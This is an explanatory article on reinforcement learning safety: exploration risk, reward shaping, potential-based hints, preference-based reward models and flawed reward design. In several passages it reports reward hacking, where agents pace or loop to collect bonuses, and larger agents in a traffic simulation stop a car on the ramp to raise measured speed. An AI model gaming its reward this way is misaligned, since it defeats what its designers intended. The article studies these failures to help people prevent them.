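# Human-guided exploration and reward shaping for safer and more transparent reinforcement learning

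## How reinforcement learning works and where a person can guide it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Engineers call the program the agent and call everything it acts on the environment. The agent acts, receives a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned higher rewards, without being given correct answers to copy. Researchers have used this method to train game-playing programs and robots, and OpenAI used it to tune ChatGPT.

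Even when the finished agent works alone, people have to define the problem, write the reward and decide when the agent is ready for use. For this reason, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that people are an essential part of the method. A person can also step in while the agent learns, by rating what it does, steering it or stopping it. Such guidance might make the agent less harmful and easier to understand, but how far it does so depends on how the agent learns.

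### A robot beside a cliff

Take a robot on a grid of twelve squares, a shrunken version of a textbook exercise called cliff walking:

```
.  .  .  .
.  .  .  .
S  x  x  G
```

The robot starts at S and has to reach G. The squares marked x are a cliff. The square the robot stands on is its **state**, and its **actions** are up, down, left and right. Each move brings a **reward** of −1, so extra moves lower the total. A move onto the cliff brings −100 and puts the robot back at S. One run from S to G is an **episode**. The robot's **policy** is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In larger problems, that rule is usually a neural network.

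The **return** is the sum of the rewards over an episode, after a **discount** that multiplies each reward by a factor gamma, between 0 and 1, for every further step into the future. The shortest safe route goes up, right three times along the edge, and down. With gamma at 0.9, its return is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656), or about −4.10. A route one row further from the cliff takes seven moves and has a return of −5.22.

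A **Q-value** is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state. For a robot that moves perfectly after its first step, going up from S has a Q-value of −4.10. Going right from S means falling, returning to the start and then walking the short route, so its Q-value is −100 + 0.9 × (−4.10), about −103.69. An agent with correct Q-values only has to take the action with the highest one, so the difficulty is in learning the values. In large problems, a neural network called a **critic** estimates them.

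### Why the agent has to fall

Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms for the job, starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every move:

new Q = old Q + alpha × (reward + gamma × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Alpha sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and alpha is 0.5. The robot goes up from S, loses a point, and the estimate for "up" drops to −0.5. The estimate for "right", still untried, remains 0. So the next time the robot is at S, stepping right, off the cliff, ranks above the sensible move, going up. Sooner or later the robot steps off, and only then does the estimate for "right" fall to about −50. A robot that keeps a separate estimate for each square and action must also learn separately about the drops from the two squares above the cliff.

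Starting with very low estimates would not solve this. The robot would then stick with the first action that turned out better than its estimate, and might never find the good route. It needs **exploration**, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. The most common method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability epsilon and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. In a physical system, actions that are not chosen at random can be dangerous too. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent that does not know how its environment responds cannot be certain of the consequences of any action, so every action is partly an experiment and may end in disaster.

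### Safe while learning, safe in use

Q-learning and SARSA behave differently on the cliff, which matters for how people might help. Q-learning computes its estimates as if the agent will always act perfectly from the next step on. SARSA, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even when that action is random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Q-learning settles on the path along the edge and keeps falling off during training, while SARSA learns a path further back.

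In the small grid, with epsilon at 0.1 and four actions, the robot makes a random step down from each edge square 2.5% of the time. Each fall loses 100 points, so passing two such squares loses about 5 points per run on average, while the detour loses 2. SARSA's estimates include those falls, so it prefers the detour. Once epsilon drops below roughly 0.04, the edge route has the higher average score again.

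*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) notes that researchers frequently train Q-learning agents with random exploration and then evaluate them without it. Evaluated this way, the edge-walking robot never falls, although it fell many times during training. **Training safety** means avoiding harm while the agent is still learning, and **deployment safety** means avoiding harm once the trained policy is in use. Q-learning on this grid has little training safety but plenty of deployment safety, as long as nothing pushes the robot sideways.

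Safe training can also produce an unsafe policy. If a person catches the robot before every fall but the learning algorithm never registers those rescues, the robot may walk off the cliff once the person leaves. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) separates methods that produce safe results from methods that also make the exploration safe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rules out a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly, even if its final policy is good.

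*Deep Reinforcement Learning* rejects the idea that safety is just one more reward term, since a violation may be both rare and catastrophic. In the grid, a penalty of 100 makes one fall equivalent to a hundred moves. Suppose a gust blows the robot off each edge square once in 200 visits. The edge route then loses an average of one point to falls and the detour loses two to extra moves, so a robot that maximises its reward takes the edge and falls, on average, once in every hundred runs. A larger penalty changes how likely a fall must be before the robot takes the detour, but it does not forbid falls.

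### When rewards are too rare to find

The cliff robot receives an informative reward at every step, but many tasks give no reward until the very end. Researchers call such rewards sparse. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, work through the simplest case. An agent walks along a line of N squares. In each square, one action moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start, and the only reward is at the far end. An agent that chooses at random needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward. For 20 squares that is about a million steps, and each additional square doubles the number. Until the agent first reaches the reward, it has nothing to learn from, because every attempt scores the same.

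Their real example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player's first reward is a key. To reach it, the player must use a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull, and climb one more ladder. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN, the 2015 program that combined Q-learning with a deep network, scored zero on the game after 200 million frames of training with epsilon-greedy exploration. These are old figures for plain random exploration and don't show how well agents can play the game now. But the doubling still affects any agent that relies on luck to find a distant reward.

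A little human help can greatly reduce how much an agent has to explore. Salimans and Chen recorded one person's game and started the agent near the end of the recording, a single jump from success. Each time the agent learned to succeed, they moved the starting point back a little, until it reached the beginning. On the line of squares, the number of steps needed grew with the square of N, to on the order of 400 for 20 squares, instead of doubling with each added square. On the Atari game, their agent scored 74,500 against the person's 71,500. The method needed only one recording, but training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. It also required restarting the game from any moment, which few robots can do in their own tasks.

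### The two jobs of a reward

A reward defines the task and guides the search for a way to do it. The sparse reward in the example above defines the task perfectly but gives the search no guidance. An obvious remedy is to add hints, which researchers call **reward shaping**, but hints meant to guide the search can also change the task that the reward defines.

Suppose an engineer replaces the cliff robot's rewards with one point for every move that brings it closer to G and nothing for a move away, counting distance in squares. Walking to the goal along the edge now gives a return of 3.10, while stepping up from S and back down forever gives 4.74, because every step back down counts as progress. The engineer meant the points as hints for reaching G, but the algorithm cannot distinguish a hint from a goal, so it treats the points as the goal. Potential-based shaping avoids this particular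 problem by setting the reward for each hint to the discounted change in a score assigned to each state.

**Reward hacking** means earning high reward through behaviour that the reward's designers did not want. For example, the robot that bobs up and down beside the start never reaches the goal, yet it scores higher than a robot that goes there as intended.

### From preferences to a reward model

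For many tasks, nobody can write a reward function. People can recognize a good backflip, for example, but would struggle to define one as a formula over joint angles. They could instead score every movement by hand, but an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and no one can watch all of it.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second network to predict the person's judgements. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practised, using the network's predictions as its reward. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from that practice and picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The network, now usually called a **reward model**, learned from the answers. Contractors spent three to five seconds on each pair and between 30 minutes and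 five hours on each task, and they judged less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

To turn choices into numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. Let R_A and R_B be the total rewards that the model assigns to clips A and B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

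P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R_A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))), the form *RENEW* (2026) also uses. The probability of choosing A therefore depends only on the gap between the totals. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 1 / (1 + 0.11), or about 90%. Training then adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave A 90%, the penalty is about 0.1 if the person chose A and about 2.3 if they chose B.

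On its own, the formula makes too little allowance for human error. As the gap grows, the predicted chance of a "wrong" answer shrinks towards zero, so one careless click on an easy pair produces a very large penalty. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The prediction then never rises above 95%, the 90% in the example becomes 86%, and no single answer can change the scores very much.

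The formula has a second weakness, which more careful comparisons cannot fix. Adding two points to the reward of every step raises the totals of two equal-length clips equally, so the predicted preferences do not change. But on the cliff grid, that change turns −1 per move into +1, and a robot that wanders safely for ever now returns 10, while one that goes straight to the goal returns 4.10. People's comparisons of equal-length clips therefore cannot be used to distinguish a reward for finishing from a reward for never finishing. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero, but the comparisons do not justify that convention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more generally that a reward model is a proxy fitted to comparisons, not an absolute measure. The choice of pairs also matters, because the model learns only coarse distinctions if every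 rejected example is obviously bad.

The method has spread despite this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, still describes the Bradley-Terry version as the canonical reward model. *RENEW* instead fits preferences to a learned model of how the environment behaves.

### What transparency can mean

People who ask for a transparent agent may mean any of three things, and the cliff robot example shows how much these meanings differ.

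A **readable reward** is one that a person can inspect and understand. The robot's reward of −1 per move and −100 per fall is about as readable as a reward can be. A reward model, by contrast, is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights which behavior it rewards.

**Predictable behaviour** means that a person can say in advance what the agent will do. A readable reward does not guarantee this. Q-learning and SARSA learn different paths from the same two reward values, so a person who has read only the reward cannot tell which path the agent will take.

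**Explained decisions** give the reason for a particular action. For the small robot, the Q-values are enough, since they show that on the first edge square going right is worth −2.71 and going down −103.69. Larger agents are harder to explain. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models whose structure people can follow directly, such as decision trees, from opaque networks that a separate technique explains afterwards, for example with a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced a choice. The readable models often do worse on complicated problems. The right explanation also depends on who needs it and when. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend summaries of the whole policy for experts deciding whether an agent is ready, and short, unobtrusive signals for someone working next to it.

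### Where a person can step in

A reinforcement learning agent receives states and rewards from its environment and sends actions back. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes how a program written by a person can sit between the two and alter any of these signals without knowledge of how the agent works inside. In the paper's grid of lava pits, the program blocks any move into the lava, leaves the agent where it is and sends it a reward of −200 or worse. The agent can then learn to avoid the lava without entering it, an idea also tested in human intervention experiments on Atari games. However, the agent receives no sign that a person was involved, so it cannot learn to distinguish the lava from a wall that carries a penalty.

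With the same arrangement, a person can change the agent's rewards, score it in real time, take full control, or have it practice in a simulator until they declare it ready. The arrangement is general because the person does not need to know how the agent works internally. But without that knowledge they cannot tell what the agent is uncertain about, and the agent has no way to request guidance. Some kinds of guidance therefore change the learning algorithm itself, such as by choosing where the agent explores or using the person's own actions as examples.

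| Entry point | What the person supplies | What it changes | On the cliff grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward terms | A bonus, penalty or formula, written before training or revised between runs | The reward the agent learns from | A penalty for standing next to the cliff |
| Live ratings | "Good" or "bad" while the agent acts | The reward, or the agent's estimate of which actions are good, depending on the algorithm | "Bad" as the robot turns towards the edge |
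| Exploration targets | A state worth reaching, or a choice of which of two states is closer to the goal | Where the agent gathers experience; the reward can stay as it was | "Try the square above G" |
| Blocked actions | A veto on a single action, given live or through a blocker trained on earlier vetoes | Which actions reach the environment, and often the reward for attempting them | Cancelling "down" on an edge square |
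| Takeovers | Direct control for a while | Which states the agent visits, and the examples available for learning | Steering the robot back to the top row |
| Judgements of simulated behaviour | Labels or preferences for behaviour from a simulator or learned model | The reward model, before the agent acts in the real environment | Marking a simulated fall as bad before any real robot moves |

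## Adding hints to the reward without changing the goal

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. They gave it extra reward for progress towards the goal. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015) that the agent then began riding in a loop. Like the cliff robot that moved up and down beside the start, it was not penalised for moving away, so it could collect the bonus indefinitely.

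An agent in a short corridor stands two steps from a goal worth 1. Gamma is 0.9, and nothing else earns a reward. Walking to the goal returns 0.9, because the reward comes on the second step and is discounted once. Pacing back and forth returns 0. If an engineer adds a bonus of 1 for every step toward the goal, walking there returns 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 2.8. Pacing earns the bonus on every second step forever and returns 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + ... ≈ 5.26, so the agent learns to pace.

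If the bonus is below about 0.27, walking to the goal is again the best policy. But that limit drops to about 0.02 when gamma is 0.99, and nobody can work it out for a sizeable task.

### Taking back every bonus

A better repair is to charge the agent for each step back. In potential-based reward shaping, a person gives every state s a score Phi(s), which is high for states that look close to success. On a move from s to s′ the agent receives, on top of the original reward, the hint

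F = gamma × Phi(s′) − Phi(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this addition does not change the set of optimal policies, whatever scores the person picks. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that did not have this form.

The proof, in the short version that Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give, adds up the hints over an episode. Discounting multiplies the hint at step t by gamma^t, so the first three contribute

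```
gamma   Phi(s1)  −          Phi(s0)
gamma^2 Phi(s2)  −  gamma   Phi(s1)
gamma^3 Phi(s3)  −  gamma^2 Phi(s2)
```

Each line adds an amount that the next line subtracts, so after T steps only gamma^T × Phi(s_T) − Phi(s0) remains. The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, gamma is below 1, and the scores are bounded. That leaves −Phi(s0), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

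In the corridor, let Phi be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −2 at the start, −1 in the middle square and 0 at the goal. The first step forward gives a hint of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. The step into the goal gives a hint of 1 plus the original reward of 1, so walking there returns 1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.9. A step back from the middle square gives a hint of −0.8, and pacing between the start and the middle square forever returns 2.0.

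| Reward | Walk to the goal | Pace for ever | Advantage of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Bonus of 1 per step closer | 2.8 | 5.26 | −2.46 |
| Potential: minus the distance | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse, that if the designer doesn't know how the environment responds to actions, potential differences are the only additions that are sure not to lead to a worse policy. Jenner and colleagues showed that this still holds when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to choose between the remaining moves. Knowing more about the task allows other additions. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified every reward change that preserves the optimal policies in a given task.

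### What the hint does for learning

Potential-based hints leave the goal unchanged but can still help an agent learn. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that an agent with these hints makes the same updates as an agent without hints whose Q-values start at the potential.

The corridor example shows why. This time the agent gets no hints, but its estimates start at −2 for both actions in the first square and −1 in the next. When it steps forward, the Q-learning update subtracts the old estimate, −2, from the reward plus the discounted best estimate in the new square, 0 + 0.9 × (−1). The result is 1.1, and for a step back it is −0.8, the same values as the earlier hints. A potential is therefore a first guess at the Q-values, which the agent can revise with experience.

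The ideal guess is the highest return achievable from each state, which in the corridor is 0.9 for the first square and 1 for the second. Every correct step then earns 0 in total and a step back earns −0.19, so the agent only has to look one move ahead. Someone who already knew these values would not need to train an agent. In practice, the potential a person supplies is a rough estimate of them.

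### Endings, changing scores and advice about actions

The proof needs extra care when episodes end, because the leftover term gamma^T × Phi(s_T) does not shrink to zero in a finite number of steps. Suppose a trapdoor beside the corridor agent ends the episode with no reward, and a designer who mistook it for a shortcut gave it a potential of 2. Falling through it now returns 0.9 × 2 + 2 = 3.8, more than the 2.9 for reaching the goal. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero fixes this. The trapdoor then returns 2.0, and reaching the goal again returns 0.9 more. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the rule also applies to the state in which a training program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

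A person may also want to revise the scores while the agent is learning. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this doesn't change the optimal policy if the agent, on leaving a state, subtracts the same score it added on arriving. The added reward is then F = gamma × Phi_{t+1}(s′) − Phi_t(s), and the terms cancel as before. However, Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds when the scores change during learning.

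Advice about actions, such as "brake here", is harder to add to the reward. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the potential to pairs of a state and an action. The leftover term is then −Phi(s, a), which depends on the action being chosen, so it no longer drops out when the agent compares actions. To recover the right policy, the agent has to add Phi(s, a) back to its learned Q-values before choosing. Suppose the true value of braking is 1 and that of swerving is 0.9, and a person's advice gives braking a potential of 0.5. The learned values are then 0.5 for braking and 0.9 for swerving, so the advice to brake makes an agent that uses those values alone swerve.

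### Turning any advice into a potential

People who know a task tend to know which actions to take but seldom have a score for every state. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states. If the expert assigns both states a potential of 1, then without discounting, the hint for moving from one to the other is 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't encourage the action.

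Their solution was to let the expert write any bonus at all and have the agent learn a matching potential. The agent trains a second set of Q-values, Phi, on the advice with its sign reversed. Once these values are accurate, they satisfy

Phi(s, a) = −advice + gamma × Phi(s′, a′)

on average, and rearranging gives gamma × Phi(s′, a′) − Phi(s, a) = advice. The hint has the potential form and yet delivers the bonus that the expert asked for. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with the goal in the far corner, the advice was a bonus for every move right or down. Agents that received the bonus directly got worse with practice as they discovered that they could go round in circles, while agents with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than agents with no advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that if Phi started at zero, nothing needed adding back and the optimal policy was safe.

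*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues including Harutyunyan, showed that this conclusion was wrong. The original proof subtracted the potential as it stood at the first step, but at every later step the amount to add back is the current potential, which is no longer zero. The corridor gives an independent reason to doubt the conclusion. If the advice is a bonus of 1 per step closer and the hint comes to equal the advice, the agent receives the same bonus that made pacing worth 5.26.

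The original experiments had used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice, which rewarded each move away from the goal, on a two-by-two grid. The agent with the learned potential never settled on the shortest path, even when they raised its initial rate of random moves from 10% to 50%. Adding back the current potential fixed this, but the corrected agent learned more slowly from *good* advice than an agent with no advice. Good advice keeps lowering Phi, so the value the agent adds back is lower than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, and the difference counts against the recommended action.

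Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns Q from the original reward and Phi from the advice, and picks the action with the highest Q − xi × Phi. The weight xi starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the advice has no influence. With PIES, the agent found the shortest path on the small grid despite bad advice, and it learned faster than an agent without advice on the large grid and a pole-balancing task.

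The difficulty with fading out advice is choosing the speed. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues faded bad advice out over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, after trying several speeds and keeping the best. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot choose that way. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) had a program learn how much weight to give each hint. An inner loop trains the policy on the original reward plus the weighted hints, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the original reward alone. In their tests, the weights could cancel a harmful hint or even reverse it. However, no theorem guarantees that this design leaves the goal unchanged, so that depends on how well the outer loop adjusts the weights.

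### When the agent still needs the hint

Fading assumes that the agent can manage without the hint by the end of training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play almost never earns a point. The hint was random network distillation, an automatic bonus for unfamiliar screens, but the methods compared in the paper accept a bonus from any source, including a person. The bonus by itself is known to distort play, because agents that receive it tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

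PIES started well in the game, but its score fell as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. A method that subtracts all the bonuses on the last step of the episode never scored. To cancel a bonus from the start of a thousand-step episode with gamma at 0.99, it has to multiply that bonus by about 23,000 to undo the discounting. Subtracting each bonus one step after it was given worked better but still scored below the plain bonus.

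Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, corrects the bonus only where it would change a decision. The agent keeps one critic for the game's reward and another for the bonus. If the first critic rates an action below the current policy's average, the program cuts the bonus just enough to keep the action below average overall. If the action is at least as good as average, the program raises the bonus wherever it would otherwise count against the action. The hint can therefore continue throughout training. The total bonus depends on what the agent does, which no potential-based method allows. This doesn't contradict the 1999 converse, which assumes no knowledge of the environment, because the critics supply such knowledge.

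The critics are unreliable early in training, so a variant called ADOPES phases the corrections in gradually. Over 20 runs, ADOPES beat the plain bonus (p = 0.038), and every version of the method beat PIES by a wide margin. The proof assumes accurate critics and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve. The test used one Atari game, where little harm is done if those assumptions fail because the agent can be discarded.

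### Getting the sign of the hint right

A potential that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can still fail to help an agent that has just started learning. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is in a corridor 20 squares from the goal. A step closer earns 0.9 × (−19) + 20 = 2.9, and a step away earns 0.9 × (−21) + 20 = 1.1. The step closer correctly earns more, but both rewards are positive. If every estimate starts at zero, whichever action the agent tries first looks better than the untried one, so the agent repeats it. A step away earns a positive reward whenever the agent is more than nine squares from the goal.

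Müller and Kudenko (2025) derive a correction that adds the constant b / (gamma − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. This raises the reward of each ordinary step by b, and the right b brings that reward into line with the starting Q-values. On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, agents found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps when b matched the starting Q-values, and did not improve otherwise. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to leave a valley and receives a reward of −1 per step. With the car's speed as the hint, the predicted value of b = 1 gave the best policies.

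The correction causes a problem at the end of an episode. With gamma at 0.95 and b = 1, the constant is −20. Ordinary steps gain 1, but the final step, when the potential returns to zero, gains 20, whether or not the agent has reached the goal. On a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, some agents learned the route almost at once, but others kept returning to the square they were on when an earlier episode ran out of time.

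### Potentials from a vision-language model

Writing a potential by hand takes expertise. Recent work instead uses a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, ask the person only for a short description of the goal. The model compares pairs of images from the agent's practice and picks the one closer to that goal. A second network learns a score from these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, as a reward model does, but the score serves as a potential. The program maps the score to a range of 0 to 0.9 so that it always stays below the goal reward of 1.

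The labels were poor. On four simulated tasks with a robot arm at a table, the model chose correctly 48% to 59% of the time, while always picking the same side would have scored 49.5%. It chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whichever order the images were in. On three tasks in a simulated kitchen, a different model chose correctly 60% to 75% of the time.

Even so, agents with the potential learned faster than agents with the original reward on all five tasks where the labels beat chance. At pressing a button, with 59% of labels correct, they also overtook agents that had a hand-written reward with detailed information about object positions. Müller and Kudenko also tried adding the same kind of learned score directly to the reward, without taking differences. That worked about as well for opening a window and a microwave, but it hindered the agents at pressing the button, turning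 on a burner and flipping a light switch. Other systems have a language model write the reward itself as code, which also lacks the guarantee.

The most informative test replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. When every label was wrong, the potential steered the agent away from the door it was supposed to open. These agents learned more slowly at first than agents without hints, but they still learned to open the door and eventually did better, possibly because even a misguided search covers more ground than random movement. Across 20 runs per setting, the hints sped up learning once about 60% of the labels were right. When hints come from a person whose judgement may be faulty, the strongest practical argument for the potential form is that mistakes slow training without changing the goal.

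### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem compares policies by their returns, so it does not cover what an agent does while learning or which policy it has reached when training stops. On the cliff grid, a potential equal to minus the distance in squares gives the robot a hint of −0.6 for the safe step up from the start, because that step leads away from the goal. Stepping off the cliff instead returns the robot to the start and earns a hint of +0.3. The penalty of 100 outweighs this hint once the robot has received it, so the optimal policy is unchanged, but the robot still has to fall to learn about the penalty.

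The effect of finite training is clearest in a robot with many joints. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) taught a simulated humanoid to run, with hints for staying upright, keeping its body at a height of 0.60 metres and moving its legs symmetrically. Putting the hints into potential form made learning only slightly faster, but it made the results much less sensitive to the weight of each hint, which they varied from a tenth to ten times its normal value. Robots that received the height bonus directly ran with their bodies at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target height, while those that received it as a potential ran at 0.639 metres. This suggests that the direct bonus had become part of the goal.

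Jeon and colleagues also departed from the theorem. Training was unstable when the hint included the discount, so they used Phi(s′) − Phi(s) and kept the agent's own discount at 0.99. As a result, the terms no longer cancel completely. Working through the sum shows that the agent keeps 1% of the value of Phi at each new state as a permanent bonus, which slightly changes the goal.

The guarantee also helps transparency, within the same limits. To understand what a fully trained agent is trying to achieve, a reader can look at the original reward and ignore the hints, even if the potential is an unreadable network. If training stopped early, the hints may explain more of the agent's behaviour than the goal.

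The most serious limit concerns safety after deployment. The cliff robot's original reward favours the edge route, even though occasional gusts make it fall once in every hundred runs. An engineer might try to keep it off the edge with a potential of −1,000 for both edge squares and 0 elsewhere. Stepping onto the edge then adds −900 to the reward, moving along it adds 100, and stepping off adds 1,000. With discounting, the total is −900 + 90 + 810 = 0. The later rewards cancel the penalty, even if the robot leaves the edge by falling.

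Such a potential may keep a robot away from the edge early in training, because it has the same effect as starting with very low value estimates there. Each exploratory visit weakens that effect, and a fully trained robot takes the edge route just as it would have without the hint. The invariance that protects a good goal from bad hints also prevents good hints from correcting a bad goal. An engineer who wants the trained robot to stay off the edge has to change the original reward, deliberately giving up the invariance. Even then, a penalty may not be enough, as later experiments with blocked actions showed.

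## Writing the reward and repairing it when it is wrong

Engineers who change the original reward seldom know exactly what the new one should be, so they usually write a weighted sum of terms, train an agent, watch it, adjust the weights and train again. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Trial and error works against faults that show up while someone is watching, but it gives little protection against rare accidents or faults that appear only when a stronger agent trains on the same reward.

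### How many crashes a reward accepts

Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points for a collision. Ignoring discounting, a car that crashes once every K kilometres scores K − 100 points over that distance, while a parked car scores nothing. Driving therefore scores higher than parking whenever K exceeds 100. By choosing the ratio of the two weights, the designer has accepted a rate of one crash every 100 kilometres, perhaps without realising it.

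In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used this kind of calculation to check published rewards. They compared a car that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway and one that stays parked. On a 10-kilometre trip with the weights above, these score 10, −95 and 0. Making up for one crash therefore takes 9.5 successful trips, or 95 kilometres. Adding the 5 kilometres driven before the crash again gives 100.

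Of the 19 driving papers reviewed, nine gave enough detail for the calculation. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash above staying parked. In the example, that would require a crash penalty below 5. By a rough estimate, even the most cautious of the nine scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where the safety standards of real roads don't apply.

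Knox and colleagues argue that designers do not have to keep the crash penalty small, even if a beginner agent crashes so often that a realistic penalty would teach it never to move. Designers can start from a competent policy, or raise the penalty to its proper value as the agent improves. The finished reward would then match the risk that people actually accept.

The papers also made such flaws hard to see. Thirteen of the 19 papers added hints to the reward, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these in detail, and none separated the hints from the goal or discussed whether they left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping does. Most of the eight judged their agents by measures other than the reward, so a reader couldn't tell whether an agent crashed because it had learned badly or because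 its reward penalised crashes too lightly.

Comparing a few drives in this way needs no training, only a person who is sure which drive is better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) develops the idea into a metric of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. The metric can mislead the designer if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

### A reward that suits only one algorithm

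Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward tuned with one algorithm still works with another. Their agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

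They tried 5,196 such rewards and varied the discount factor, the learning rate and the algorithm. Some rewards produced high scores in one setting and low scores in another, and the rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated. A reward can thus overfit a learning algorithm, much as a model can overfit its training data.

Then they asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for this task. Of these, 68% overfitted their rewards. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended, even though the task took place on a small grid. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time.

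A reward can rank states in a plausible order and still favour the wrong behaviour. For example, an agent might earn 1 per step when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.7 when it is only hungry, and −1 when it is both. If it eats for ten steps, walks six steps to the water while hungry and thirsty, and walks six steps back while only hungry, it earns 10 − 6 + 4.2 = 8.2 over 22 steps, or about 0.37 per step. An agent that stands at the water and never eats is always hungry but thirsty on only about one step in ten, so it earns more, at 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.53 per step.

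### Stronger agents find more of the flaws

Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to tune the reward. If so, the final agent has more chance to find flaws in the reward that the earlier agents missed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) studied this with nine deliberately wrong rewards in simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each wrong reward and scored the results with the intended reward.

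For five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the intended score, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the goal was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Stopping can earn a higher reward even though the people in the stopped car never get to work. For example, if nine cars drive at 30 metres per second and a tenth stands still, the average speed is 27, which is higher than if all ten slowed to 25.

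Pan and colleagues got similar results in selected tests when they gave the agent more training, finer control of its actions or better information. In most cases the wrong reward was positively correlated with the intended one, even among the trained agents, so a designer who checks that the two usually agree could still miss the problem. But a wrong reward did not always cause harm. In the Atari game, larger agents rewarded for surviving without shooting also earned more points, because they passed more checkpoints.

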